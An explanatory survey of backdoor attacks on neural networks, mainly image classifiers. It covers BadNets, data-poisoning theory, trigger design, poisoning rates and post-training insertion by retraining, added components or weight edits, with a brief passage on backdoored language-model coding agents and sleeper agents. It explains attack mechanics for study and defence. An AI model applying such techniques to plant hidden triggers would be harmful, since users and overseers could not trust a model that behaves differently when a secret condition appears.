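# Backdoor attacks on deep neural networks and how the trigger is encoded in feature maps

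## Image classifiers, feature maps and backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input meets a condition an attacker chose. In an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, the condition is usually the presence of a visual pattern called the trigger, such as a small sticker or a faint overlay. The classifier labels pictures sensibly when the trigger is absent, but gives any picture containing it a target label chosen by the attacker, regardless of what else the picture shows. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019) describes the best-known example, a traffic-sign recogniser that handled ordinary stop signs well but classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed-limit sign.

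The backdoor is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If it is confined to a few identifiable parts of the network, a defender can try to find and disable them. This approach will fail or ruin the classifier if the backdoor is spread throughout the network. Researchers have found both cases, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the parts are.

### How a convolutional network classifies an image

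Most of the networks in this research are convolutional neural networks. Such a network receives a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour image as three grids. Its first layer applies a set of filters to the image. Each filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three or five by five. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and records the sum. It then moves the filter over by a pixel and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole image. The recorded sums form a new grid called a feature map.

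For example, a filter with two adjacent weights, −1 and 1, and no bias turns a row of pixels with values 10, 10, 200, 200 into 0, 190, 0. The output is zero where the row is flat and large where it goes from dark to bright. The reverse row, 200, 200, 10, 10, gives 0, −190, 0. The network then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. After ReLU, the first row keeps its 190 and the second is all zeros, so the filter now detects only edges that go from dark to bright. ReLU also makes it useful to have several layers, because a stack of weighted sums with nothing in between would amount to one weighted sum. It also lets a feature map stay at zero for most images and respond strongly to a few, as a trigger detector would.

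Gu and colleagues write the output of layer $i$ as $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and biases, and $\phi$ is the activation function. A convolutional layer is the special case in which most of the weights are zero and the rest repeat, because the layer applies the same small filter at every position.

Their network for recognising handwritten digits is small. It takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels and applies sixteen five-by-five filters. These produce sixteen feature maps, each 24 by 24, because a five-pixel filter fits into 24 positions along a 28-pixel side. A pooling step then averages each two-by-two block, reducing each map to 12 by 12. The second convolutional layer has 32 filters, each covering all sixteen incoming maps with a separate five-by-five grid of weights for each map. A filter in this layer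 can therefore respond to a combination of features, such as one kind of edge above another. The layer produces 32 maps of 8 by 8, which a second pooling step reduces to 4 by 4. Each unit in the next layer of 512 takes all of those values as input, and a last layer turns the 512 results into ten scores, one per digit.

Larger networks repeat the convolutional step many more times. Earlier research cited by Gu and colleagues suggests that the first layers encode edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes.

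The raw scores at the end are the logits. Softmax converts them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ for the logit $z_k$ of class $k$, without changing their order, so the network predicts the class with the largest logit. A backdoor can therefore work by raising the logit of the attacker's chosen class above the rest. Suppose a picture of a stop sign produces a logit of 9 for "stop" and 4 for "speed limit". If a feature map responds to a sticker on the sign and raises the speed-limit logit by 6, the prediction becomes "speed limit", 10 against 9, even if every other map responds to the stop sign as before.

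Papers use the terms for these parts inconsistently. Gu and colleagues use "neuron" for a single value in a layer and "channel" for all the neurons that share one filter, so a four-by-four map is one channel of sixteen neurons. Many later papers, especially those about pruning (disabling parts of a network), call the entire channel a neuron. "Feature map" strictly means the grid of values a channel holds for a given image. Because each filter fills one channel with one map, all three terms often refer to the same unit, and a statement that ten neurons carry a backdoor may mean ten values or ten whole maps.

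### The two conditions

Gu and colleagues define the attack in terms of a user and a trainer. The user wants a trained network and specifies its architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers. The trainer returns the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer and tests the network on a validation set, a collection of labelled images that the trainer never gets. If the accuracy reaches a threshold $a^*$, the user accepts the network.

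A malicious trainer needs weights $\Theta_{adv}$ that meet two conditions. The accuracy on the validation set must pass:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta_{adv}}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*$$

And for every input $x$ that carries the trigger, which they write as $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$, the network must output the attacker's label $l(x)$, where an honestly trained network $F_{\Theta^*}$ would output something else:

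$$\arg\max F_{\Theta_{adv}}(x) = l(x) \ne \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

The label $l(x)$ may depend on the image. An attacker might make the network label every triggered image as one class, only triggered stop signs as "speed limit", or each triggered digit as the next one up. Gu and colleagues also allow for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success.

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives a stricter definition, which requires the backdoored model to always give the same output as a benign model on inputs without the trigger. Real attacks rarely meet either definition exactly. They succeed on most triggered images and slightly reduce accuracy on clean ones, so experiments report rates for both.

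The first condition separates a backdoor from cruder sabotage. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Shen and others that poisoned collaborative training and made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time. Anyone who tested that network on ordinary images of the class would have noticed the errors.

Validation accuracy, the share of validation images that a network labels correctly, doesn't reveal a backdoor, because those images are all clean and the attacker's chosen errors appear only on images with the trigger. Two networks that agree on every clean image get the same score, even if they label images with the trigger very differently. A bigger validation set doesn't help if the added images are also clean. For their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they put the trigger was dark in all the ordinary images. The networks with a single-pixel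 trigger and one target digit had clean error within 0.17 percentage points of that of a network without a backdoor.

A user cannot realistically try every possible trigger. A three-by-three greyscale patch with 256 brightness levels can take about 5 × 10²¹ forms, before counting the places it could go. The search is easier than this number suggests if the network also responds to patterns close to the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reported that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often still set off backdoors in language models. Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger through a systematic search, whereas an accuracy test on clean images does not look for triggers.

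### How backdoors differ from adversarial examples

Image classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network misclassify them. The attacker finds a change that exploits what the network learned during training that nobody tampered with. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas an attacker inserts a backdoor into the model.

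Researchers have attacked stop sign recognition with both adversarial examples and backdoors. Evtimov and others computed sticker patterns that fooled a network they had not tampered with, so the patterns depended on the network. Gu and colleagues chose a Post-it note first and then trained a network to respond to it. An attacker who can train the network this way can choose a trigger that nobody would find odd.

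Backdoor attacks and adversarial perturbations sometimes overlap. Universal perturbations are single patterns that cause a network without a backdoor to misclassify many different images. From the outside, such a pattern behaves much like a trigger, so finding one does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes hybrid attacks that need both a poisoned model and a specially computed change to the image.

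A defender who can inspect the network may be able to remove a backdoor with little loss of accuracy if the backdoor was added in feature maps of its own. Adversarial examples exploit features that the network uses for its real task, so removing those features would hurt ordinary accuracy. Gu and colleagues also expected that solving the problem of adversarial examples would not stop backdoors, since neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat them specially.

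### How backdoors get in

Outsourced training gives the attacker the most freedom. Training a large network takes expensive hardware, so many users rent it or hire someone else to train the network. Gu and colleagues illustrate the demand by noting that the price of one 16-GPU Amazon machine hit its maximum of $144 an hour two days before the 2017 deadline of NIPS, the biggest machine-learning conference. A malicious trainer can alter the data, change the training settings or set weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture. The attacker would ideally use two networks side by side, one to classify the image and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that switches between them, but the user would spot the extra parts. Both jobs must therefore fit into the one network the user asked for, and it is not obvious in advance which part of it will detect the trigger.

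An attacker who only supplies third-party data has less control. The user runs the training, and the attacker controls only some of the training images and perhaps their labels. The poisoned samples also remain in the training set, where the defender can look for them.

A user may also download a trained model from an online repository and adapt it to a new task, typically by retraining only its last layers. Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive this retraining. Abbasi and colleagues are particularly concerned about pre-trained encoders, networks that turn images into general-purpose features, because one compromised encoder can pass its backdoor to many classifiers built on it. A user who downloads a model has its weights and perhaps a few clean images, but no training data to inspect. Much of the research on finding and disabling backdoor feature maps assumes a defender in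 this position.

More rarely, attackers insert a backdoor by putting malicious code in a training library, which Li and colleagues discuss, or by flipping bits in the memory of the machine that runs the model.

These worries have persisted as the field has moved from image classifiers to language models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report of 12 November 2026, concerns coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. It warns that the familiar routes of poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's machine. Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had described how edits to fewer than ten neurons could put a backdoor into an agent. Pogorelec (2026) reports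 in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that those neurons had rarely been active before the edit, and that Microsoft had seen no attacker use the technique. This is evidence that such attacks are feasible, but it gives little indication of how often they happen.

It remains hard to check a downloaded model for backdoors. Malware scanners can catch malicious code in a model's files, but a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, like the rest of the weights. Pogorelec reported that reliably detecting the edited neurons required comparing them with the original weights, which a user may not have. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in *Kerkoporta* (2026) that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

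### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers mostly evaluate backdoored classifiers with three metrics. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that get their true label. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's chosen label. Robust accuracy (RA) is the share of triggered images that still get their true label.

For example, a network might classify 100 triggered images, none of which belongs to the target class. If it gives 90 of them the target label, 6 their true label and 4 some other label, the ASR is 90% and the RA is 6%. The last four images count towards neither rate, so the two rates need not add up to 100%.

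Because of that gap, a low ASR alone doesn't show that a defence worked. Suppose a repair brings the ASR on those 100 images down to 2%. If 85 of them now get their true label, the classifier has mostly recovered. If only 30 do and the other 68 are assigned to various wrong classes, the attacker can no longer choose the output, but a sticker still makes the classifier mislabel most of the images.

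Abbasi and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) over the whole test set, as the probability that $f_\theta(T(x;\tau)) = y_{tgt}$, where $T$ adds the trigger $\tau$ to the image $x$. With ten classes of equal size, a tenth of the images already belong to the target class, so a network with no backdoor that classified every image correctly despite the trigger would still score 10%. Many studies therefore exclude images of the target class.

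Robust accuracy also needs to be compared with the accuracy of a network with no backdoor on the same triggered images, because a trigger can cover part of the picture. When Gu and colleagues put their yellow square on traffic signs, the accuracy of such a network fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A repaired network that scored 82% on those signs would therefore have recovered about as much accuracy as possible.

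## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to add the trigger to some of the training images, give those images the target label, and let training run as usual. Training produces a trigger detector because detecting the trigger removes the errors on the poisoned samples and adds almost none on the others. The attacker does not have to design the detector or decide which weights should hold it.

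### Why training learns the trigger

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and agrees with the label, and large when it is confident and disagrees. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the objective for a poisoned training set as two sums:

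$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j), \hat{y}_j)$$

The first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the poisoned samples, where $\hat{x}_j$ is an image with the trigger and $\hat{y}_j$ is usually the target label. The training algorithm receives all the samples as one dataset and treats them alike.

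Suppose a digit recogniser has 10,000 training images, and 100 of them are sevens with a bright pixel in the corner and the label "one". Suppose also that the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on each clean image, but gives "one" a probability of 0.001 on each poisoned seven. The 9,900 clean images then have a loss of about 0.01 each, or 99 in total, and the poisoned ones have a loss of about 6.9 each, or 690 in total. The poisoned images are 1% of the data but account for 87% of the loss, so training can reduce the loss most by fitting them.

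The network could reduce that 690 in several ways. It could classify more sevens as "one", but this would raise the loss on the clean sevens. It could memorise the 100 images individually, which takes many separate adjustments. Or it could respond to the bright pixel, which appears in all 100 images and in no clean image.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and this favours the bright pixel. Take a weight $w$ that connects the activation $h$ of some feature map to the target logit. With cross-entropy, one training step changes it by

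$$\Delta w \;\propto\; \sum_x h(x)\,\big(y_t(x) - p_t(x)\big)$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the image has the target label and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the probability the network gives to the target class. For a map that responds to the horizontal stroke of a seven, the poisoned sevens push the weight up, but the clean sevens push it back down as soon as their $p_t$ rises. A map that responds only to the corner pixel has $h = 0$ on every clean image. Only poisoned samples contribute to its sum, and each contribution is positive, so the weight grows until the network fits them. The same error signal also travels back to earlier layers and strengthens whichever filters already responded a little to the pixel.

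Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out this process exactly for a model with a single unit:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The sign of $f$ determines which of two classes the model predicts. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts those samples by a trigger of strength $\alpha$, and relabels them as the other class. Without poison, training sets $\beta$ to zero because the squared term doesn't help separate the clean classes. With poison, $\beta$ becomes negative, and its magnitude grows in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$ at small poisoning rates. The squared term then pushes inputs that lie far along the trigger direction towards the target class. On a triggered input, this push is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, compared with only $\pi\alpha^2$ in a purely linear model, which has no squared term.

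An attacker who uses 100 times fewer poisoned samples therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the model that can learn a detector. Seddik and Seddik confirmed these rates on samples from Gaussian distributions fitted to pairs of image classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In one MNIST case, with 1% of the source class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the detector and 15% without it. These samples are much simpler than real pictures, and the theory assumes that $u$ already points at the trigger. However, an ordinary neural network showed the same gap. At every poisoning rate, the attack worked with a weaker trigger when training could change the network's features than when they stayed fixed.

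### Why clean accuracy survives

The detector often doesn't harm performance on the clean task, even though the two must share weights. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain that a model with spare capacity can end up "learning two classifiers in one", the true classifier on ordinary inputs and the attacker's on triggered ones.

In the digit images of Gu and colleagues, the corner pixel used as a trigger is dark in every clean image. Its value there is zero, so a linear classifier's weight on that pixel has no effect on clean predictions, and training on poisoned samples can change that weight freely. Manoj and Blum generalise this to data that occupies only some of the dimensions available to the model. If there are enough unused dimensions, even a randomly chosen trigger works, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the data looks like.

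Manoj and Blum measure a model family's room for a backdoor with a quantity called memorization capacity. Given a classifier $h$ that labels the real data correctly, the capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the model family can label in all $2^k$ possible ways while still agreeing with $h$ on the real data. A backdoor needs one such set, the images with the trigger. They also found natural settings where no backdoor of this kind can succeed. In another case, training requires a wide margin between the classes, and the trigger moves an image by less than that margin. The model then cannot fit all the poisoned samples, and the remaining training error reveals them.

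Seddik and Seddik found a further reason, which holds even without unused dimensions. At a small poisoning rate $\pi$, the poison shifts the decision boundary so that one clean class gains about as much accuracy as the other loses. The net loss in accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, so halving the poisoning rate cuts the loss to a quarter. This result assumes two symmetric classes of equal size.

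Experiments partly support the capacity account. Abad and colleagues compared four networks and found that VGG, the one with the most neurons, was generally the easiest to backdoor. But a backdoor does not require a large network. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success rates of 97% to 100% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for simple classifiers, including random forests and linear support vector machines. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, for the linear model at a poisoning rate of 20%. On images this simple, placing the trigger in a part of the input that the clean task hardly uses seems to be enough.

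### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues tested whether a network with a fixed architecture could learn both tasks. They added copies of some images to their digit network's training set, marked with a trigger that was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the corner. The single-target attack aimed to make the network read one digit as another when the trigger was present, and they tried all 90 pairs. They counted errors against the attacker's labels, so a low error rate means a successful attack. With the single-pixel trigger, the highest error rate for any pair was 0.09%, when the attacker wanted ones to be read as fives.

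The all-to-all attack trains the network to read each triggered digit as the next one up. This task is harder because raising a single logit isn't enough. The network has to recognise both the digit and the trigger and combine the two. The backdoored network's average error was only 0.56% on triggered digits and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with 0.50% on clean digits for the network without a backdoor.

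Gu and colleagues also tested poisoning 10%, 33% and 50% of the training set. More poison lowered the error on triggered images and raised it on clean ones, and 10% was enough for the attack to work. In the digit networks, they saw filters that seemed to respond specifically to the trigger.

Traffic signs were a more realistic test because the signs and the stickers on them appear at different sizes and angles. The task was to detect signs in 8,612 road images and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Gu and colleagues used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. For each trigger, they trained a separate network to classify stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs.

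| Network | Triggered stop signs read as speed limit | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on real speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 3.6 to 12 points, although the averages look harmless. A user who compared per-class accuracy with that of an honestly trained network might have become suspicious, particularly of the network with the bomb trigger.

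In a separate attack, the yellow square was meant to make the network assign any sign to a random wrong class. Accuracy on signs with the square dropped to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how reliably. According to Abbasi and colleagues, later studies by Wenger and others found that everyday objects such as sunglasses and stickers were highly effective triggers under many conditions, but that their effectiveness depended on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

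### What the network has to detect

A small patch is an easy trigger to learn. It looks the same each time and often sits in the same place, so a few filters can match it directly and respond strongly at one spot.

Later triggers are harder to see, and most are also harder to detect with a single filter. Chen and others (2017) blended a second image faintly over the whole picture. Each pixel changes only a little, so the network has to add up weak signals over a large area.

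Any image can be described as a sum of waves, with long waves for broad shading and short ones for fine detail. To add a frequency trigger, the attacker changes the strength of certain waves, which slightly alters pixels all over the image. The network then has to detect a faint, regular texture instead of a shape.

WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched, instead of adding a pattern. The trigger appears as displaced lines and edges, so it looks different in every image. Abad and colleagues explain that WaNet's training data also includes images with other distortions and their correct labels. The network therefore has to recognise the particular warp rather than treat every distortion as the trigger.

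Some attacks compute a different trigger for each image. In Nguyen and Tran's 2020 attack, a second network generates the trigger from the image, and a trigger made for one image is not supposed to work on another. No fixed template would match all these triggers, so the backdoored network has to check whether the trigger belongs to the image. Another attack, SSBA, uses an encoder to hide a short string of data in each image. The pixel changes vary, but they all come from the same encoder, so the backdoored network can learn to recognise its traces.

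A trigger can also be something natural, such as a pair of glasses or a reflection in a window. A network may already have features for these, in which case training only has to connect those features to the target class. Some attacks shape the trigger's effect inside the network to resemble normal features.

In all these families, the attacker can change the labels or keep them, and this affects how strongly training favours the trigger. If a seven with the trigger has the label "one", only the trigger explains the label. If the attacker puts the trigger on real ones and keeps their labels, the network can fit them from the shape of the digit, so training does much less to make it learn the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that, with a tenth of the target class poisoned, one of two attacks that keep the true labels succeeded on 48%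 of triggered images and the other on under 2%. Attackers who keep the true labels often make the original content of the poisoned images harder to use, so that the network relies on the trigger.

### Which images change class

*DeBackdoor* (2025) distinguishes attacks that use one target label for all inputs from all-to-all attacks like the digit experiment. With a single target, the network can implement the backdoor with a trigger detector that raises one logit.

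Other attacks cover only one or a few source classes. The training data may then contain triggered stop signs labeled "speed limit" but no triggered warning signs, so the loss does not determine how the network should classify a triggered warning sign. A network that responds only to the trigger would label it "speed limit" too. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) measures this effect as collateral damage, the share of triggered images from classes outside the attack that the network assigns to the target class. If this share is low, the network has learned to respond to the trigger and the source class together.

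### Trigger size, position and poisoning rate

Researchers have tended to test attacks with different triggers, datasets and networks, which makes the results hard to compare. Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks to separate the effects of these choices. They used four architectures (AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. They varied the size, position and colour of square trigger patches, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images.

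The size of the trigger patch mattered more than the poisoning rate. In one case, with 1% of the training data poisoned, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack success rate on ResNet from 40% to over 90%. In another case, a larger patch raised the rate on GoogLeNet from around 10% to over 80%. Once the patch was large, adding more poisoned samples made little difference. Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, had also found that larger triggers succeeded more often in almost all cases, in text and sound as well as images.

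No patch position or colour worked best in every case. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image disappears into the black background, whereas a white one stands out. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, smaller patches worked less well in the middle, where they overlap with the object. On TinyImageNet, patches worked in the middle but mostly failed in the corners. Koffas found that the effect of position also depends on the network.

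The less visible triggers needed more poisoned training data. At a poisoning rate of 2%, attacks succeeded 99% of the time with patches, 90% with SSBA and 59% with WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. Clean accuracy fell more at higher poisoning rates, but by less than one percentage point in nearly all cases. The exception was ResNet on TinyImageNet, which lost about two points.

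These numbers come from transfer learning, which probably influenced the results. Abad and colleagues started with pretrained networks and kept most of the layers frozen. Such a network cannot build new filters for the trigger and has to rely on its existing ones. If those barely respond to a small patch, more copies of the patch will not help much, but a larger patch may activate them. AlexNet's attack success rate, for example, was close to zero until Abad and colleagues unfroze more of its layers. They also concluded that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch.

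The theory of Seddik and Seddik predicts that patch size has a strong effect even without frozen layers. The total change a patch makes to an image grows roughly with its side length, so doubling the side doubles $\alpha$. Where the effect depends on $\pi\alpha^2$, this is equivalent to using four times as many poisoned samples, and where it depends on $\pi\alpha^4$, sixteen times as many. This is only a rough guide, because a real network's response also depends on where the patch is and what surrounds it.

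### How few poisoned samples are enough

Newer attacks need far less poisoned data than the 10% that Gu and colleagues used. *IU* (2026) reports a success rate of 72% with two poisoned images per class, or 0.16% of the training data. An earlier method succeeded only 0.4% of the time with the same amount, although the two performed about equally well at higher poisoning rates. A minimum poisoning rate is therefore hard to name, because it depends so much on how the attacker chooses the trigger.

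It is also unclear whether the share of poisoned samples is the right measure. In Manoj and Blum's theory, the number of poisoned samples that guarantees success does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the share can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. However, the guarantee is very loose. For a linear classifier on MNIST-sized images and a failure rate of 1%, their formula gives about 78,500 poisoned samples before constant factors, more than the 70,000 images in all of MNIST.

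In Seddik and Seddik's model, by contrast, the poisoned share of the training data matters. If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed, the trigger must get slowly stronger as the clean data grows. Manoj and Blum assume that the model fits every training example, so it learns the poisoned samples however much clean data there is. Seddik and Seddik's single unit cannot fit every example, so it must trade errors on the poisoned samples against errors on the clean ones. Large networks often fit nearly all their training data, which brings them closer to Manoj and Blum's assumption.

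Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker needs to know general facts such as the size of the training set and the range of the data, but none of the individual training examples. Because there is only one poisoned sample, it has to be extreme. For linear classifiers, the size required by the proof grows with the amount of clean data, which for a big dataset can put the sample far outside the range of ordinary images. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets, much smaller values gave a success rate of 100%. The theorem covers linear models and fully connected networks but not convolutional ones, and the researchers did not study whether a defender would notice the sample.

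## Backdoors added to an already trained model

An attacker can also add a backdoor after training by altering the finished model. This requires access to the model's weights or code, but not necessarily to its training data. *LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes several people with this kind of access. A provider can publish a backdoored model, anyone can download a clean model and republish an altered copy, and an employee may be able to change the files of a system already in use.

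In a poisoning attack, training determines which feature maps detect the trigger. Someone who alters a finished model can choose where to put the backdoor, so researchers who insert backdoors this way know their location and roughly how many units they occupy. Inspecting the training data won't help the defender, because the data contains no poisoned samples. However, a clean original often exists for comparison. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, note that practitioners seldom consider even a simple integrity check, which would compare a model file with a trusted record.

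Published attacks of this kind retrain part of the network, add a component to it, or edit its existing weights.

### Retraining around chosen neurons

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, attacked five already trained models, including a public face recogniser, without using their training data. They first continued training the face recogniser on a new dataset of other people's faces with a trigger added. The resulting network gave the target label to 99% of triggered faces from the new dataset, but to only 36% of those from the original one. The extra training had changed the weights too little to outweigh the high logit that a face from the original dataset produces for the correct person.

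The method that worked reverses the order of a poisoning attack, which starts with the trigger. Liu, Ma and colleagues first picked an internal neuron, then computed a trigger that activated it strongly, and retrained the later layers to connect that neuron to the target label. To preserve clean accuracy without the original photographs, they generated substitute images that the network confidently assigned to each person. In the main face experiments, the neuron was a single unit in a fully connected layer, much smaller than a feature map.

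The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of neuron. For one well-chosen neuron, the computed trigger raised the activation from 0 to 107, and the attack succeeded on 91.6% of triggered faces from the original dataset. For a randomly chosen neuron, the activation stayed at 0 and the success rate was 47.4%. Computing a trigger directly for the target person's output unit gave a success rate of only 18.7%.

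Liu, Ma and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. The attack succeeded on 86.8% of triggered faces from the original dataset with one neuron, 81.3% with two and 53.4% with every neuron in the layer. Clean accuracy fell by 6.4, 6.6 and 15.8 percentage points respectively. They attribute the poor result with all neurons to the inclusion of some that are hard to activate from the part of the image that holds the trigger. But in a smaller speech recogniser, where most neurons were easy to activate, the attack succeeded every time with one, two or all of them.

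The backdoor that used a single neuron to detect the trigger also depended on changes to several later layers. Retraining adjusted these layers, partly to strengthen the neuron's connection to the target label and partly to weaken other connections that would otherwise have produced false matches.

Another experiment tested whether the detector survives when a user adapts the model. The researchers took a backdoored network that estimated age and retrained its last two layers to recognise gender. The new network correctly classified 76.2% of clean images but only 56.0% of triggered ones. A network adapted from a clean model scored 76.7% on clean images and 74.8% on triggered ones. The target age group no longer existed as an output, but the trigger still disturbed the layers that the user had kept.

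### Adding a component

Gu and colleagues assumed that a user who had specified the architecture would notice extra parts. But people who download a model usually take the architecture along with the weights, and many don't look at it closely. Liu, Li and colleagues surveyed 400 people who work on machine learning or security. In that survey, 54.8% of security researchers, 44.6% of machine-learning researchers and 21.8% of practitioners said they would read the source code of a third-party model.

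LoneNeuron, an attack by Liu, Li and colleagues, adds one neuron between the first convolutional layer and its activation function. When the neuron detects a particular pattern in the first layer's output, it perturbs the features passed to the next layers, which then produce the target label. They report that the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images, with no loss of clean accuracy. On two speech datasets it succeeded on only 73.9% and 75.4% of words, which they attribute to having trained the neuron less thoroughly there.

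Clean accuracy stays nearly the same because ordinary images almost never contain the pattern. If the pattern has $N$ bits and each bit matches by chance half the time, a clean image matches all of them with probability $2^{-N}$. For eight bits, that is about 39 images in 10,000, and the measured rates were between 37 and 40 in 10,000. Longer patterns made accidental matches negligible.

The added neuron still depends on learned features. If a user retrains the first convolutional layer, its output changes and the old triggers no longer produce the pattern that the neuron detects. The neuron remains in the network but stays inactive.

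*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor component with no trainable weights. The component reads the raw image through an extra connection and disturbs a later layer when it detects the trigger. Because it bypasses the convolutional feature maps, a defender who examined each of them would find no trigger detector.

The researchers compared an architectural backdoor with two backdoors stored in the weights, one from poisoned data and one from direct editing. All three worked in the original network. The researchers then reset the weights and trained the networks to recognise the faces of twelve celebrities. The two weight-based backdoors disappeared, but the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy on triggered images to that of random guessing. In one example, the network classified every triggered face as Will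 Smith.

The attacker could cause errors but could not have chosen Will Smith, or any other particular label, in advance, because the added component treats all classes alike and the effect of the disturbance depends on weights that the user trains later. The extra connection is also visible to anyone who examines the architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting networks that have such a connection from input to output, and searching automatically for components whose output always stays within the same fixed bounds. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that no mainstream benchmark yet includes detailed annotations of malicious structures, which makes it hard to measure how completely a defence removes them.

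### Editing existing weights

An attacker who does not change the architecture has to put the backdoor in existing units. This is possible because large networks have spare capacity. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, disabled the filters of a convolutional network one at a time, and for about 90% of them accuracy fell by less than 5%.

Qi and colleagues showed most clearly how few feature maps a backdoor needs. They replaced a narrow path through a trained classifier with a small, separately trained trigger detector. In most cases the path was one channel wide, so the backdoor had a single feature map in each convolutional layer. These maps barely activated on clean images but responded to the trigger, and the path's output then raised the target logit. The table gives the median results for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the much larger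 ImageNet.

| Network | Dataset | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 |

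The attack succeeded almost every time in all the networks, but the loss of accuracy varied widely. VGG-16 has between 64 and 512 channels in each convolutional layer, so losing one hardly matters. In the best case its accuracy fell by only 0.02 points. Losing a channel matters more in narrower networks. MobileNet-V2's accuracy fell by 9 or 13 points, which a user who knew its expected accuracy would probably notice.

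Qi and colleagues picked the paths arbitrarily, without examining what the channels did. A backdoor can therefore occupy almost any channel in a wide network, so a defender has no obvious place to start looking.

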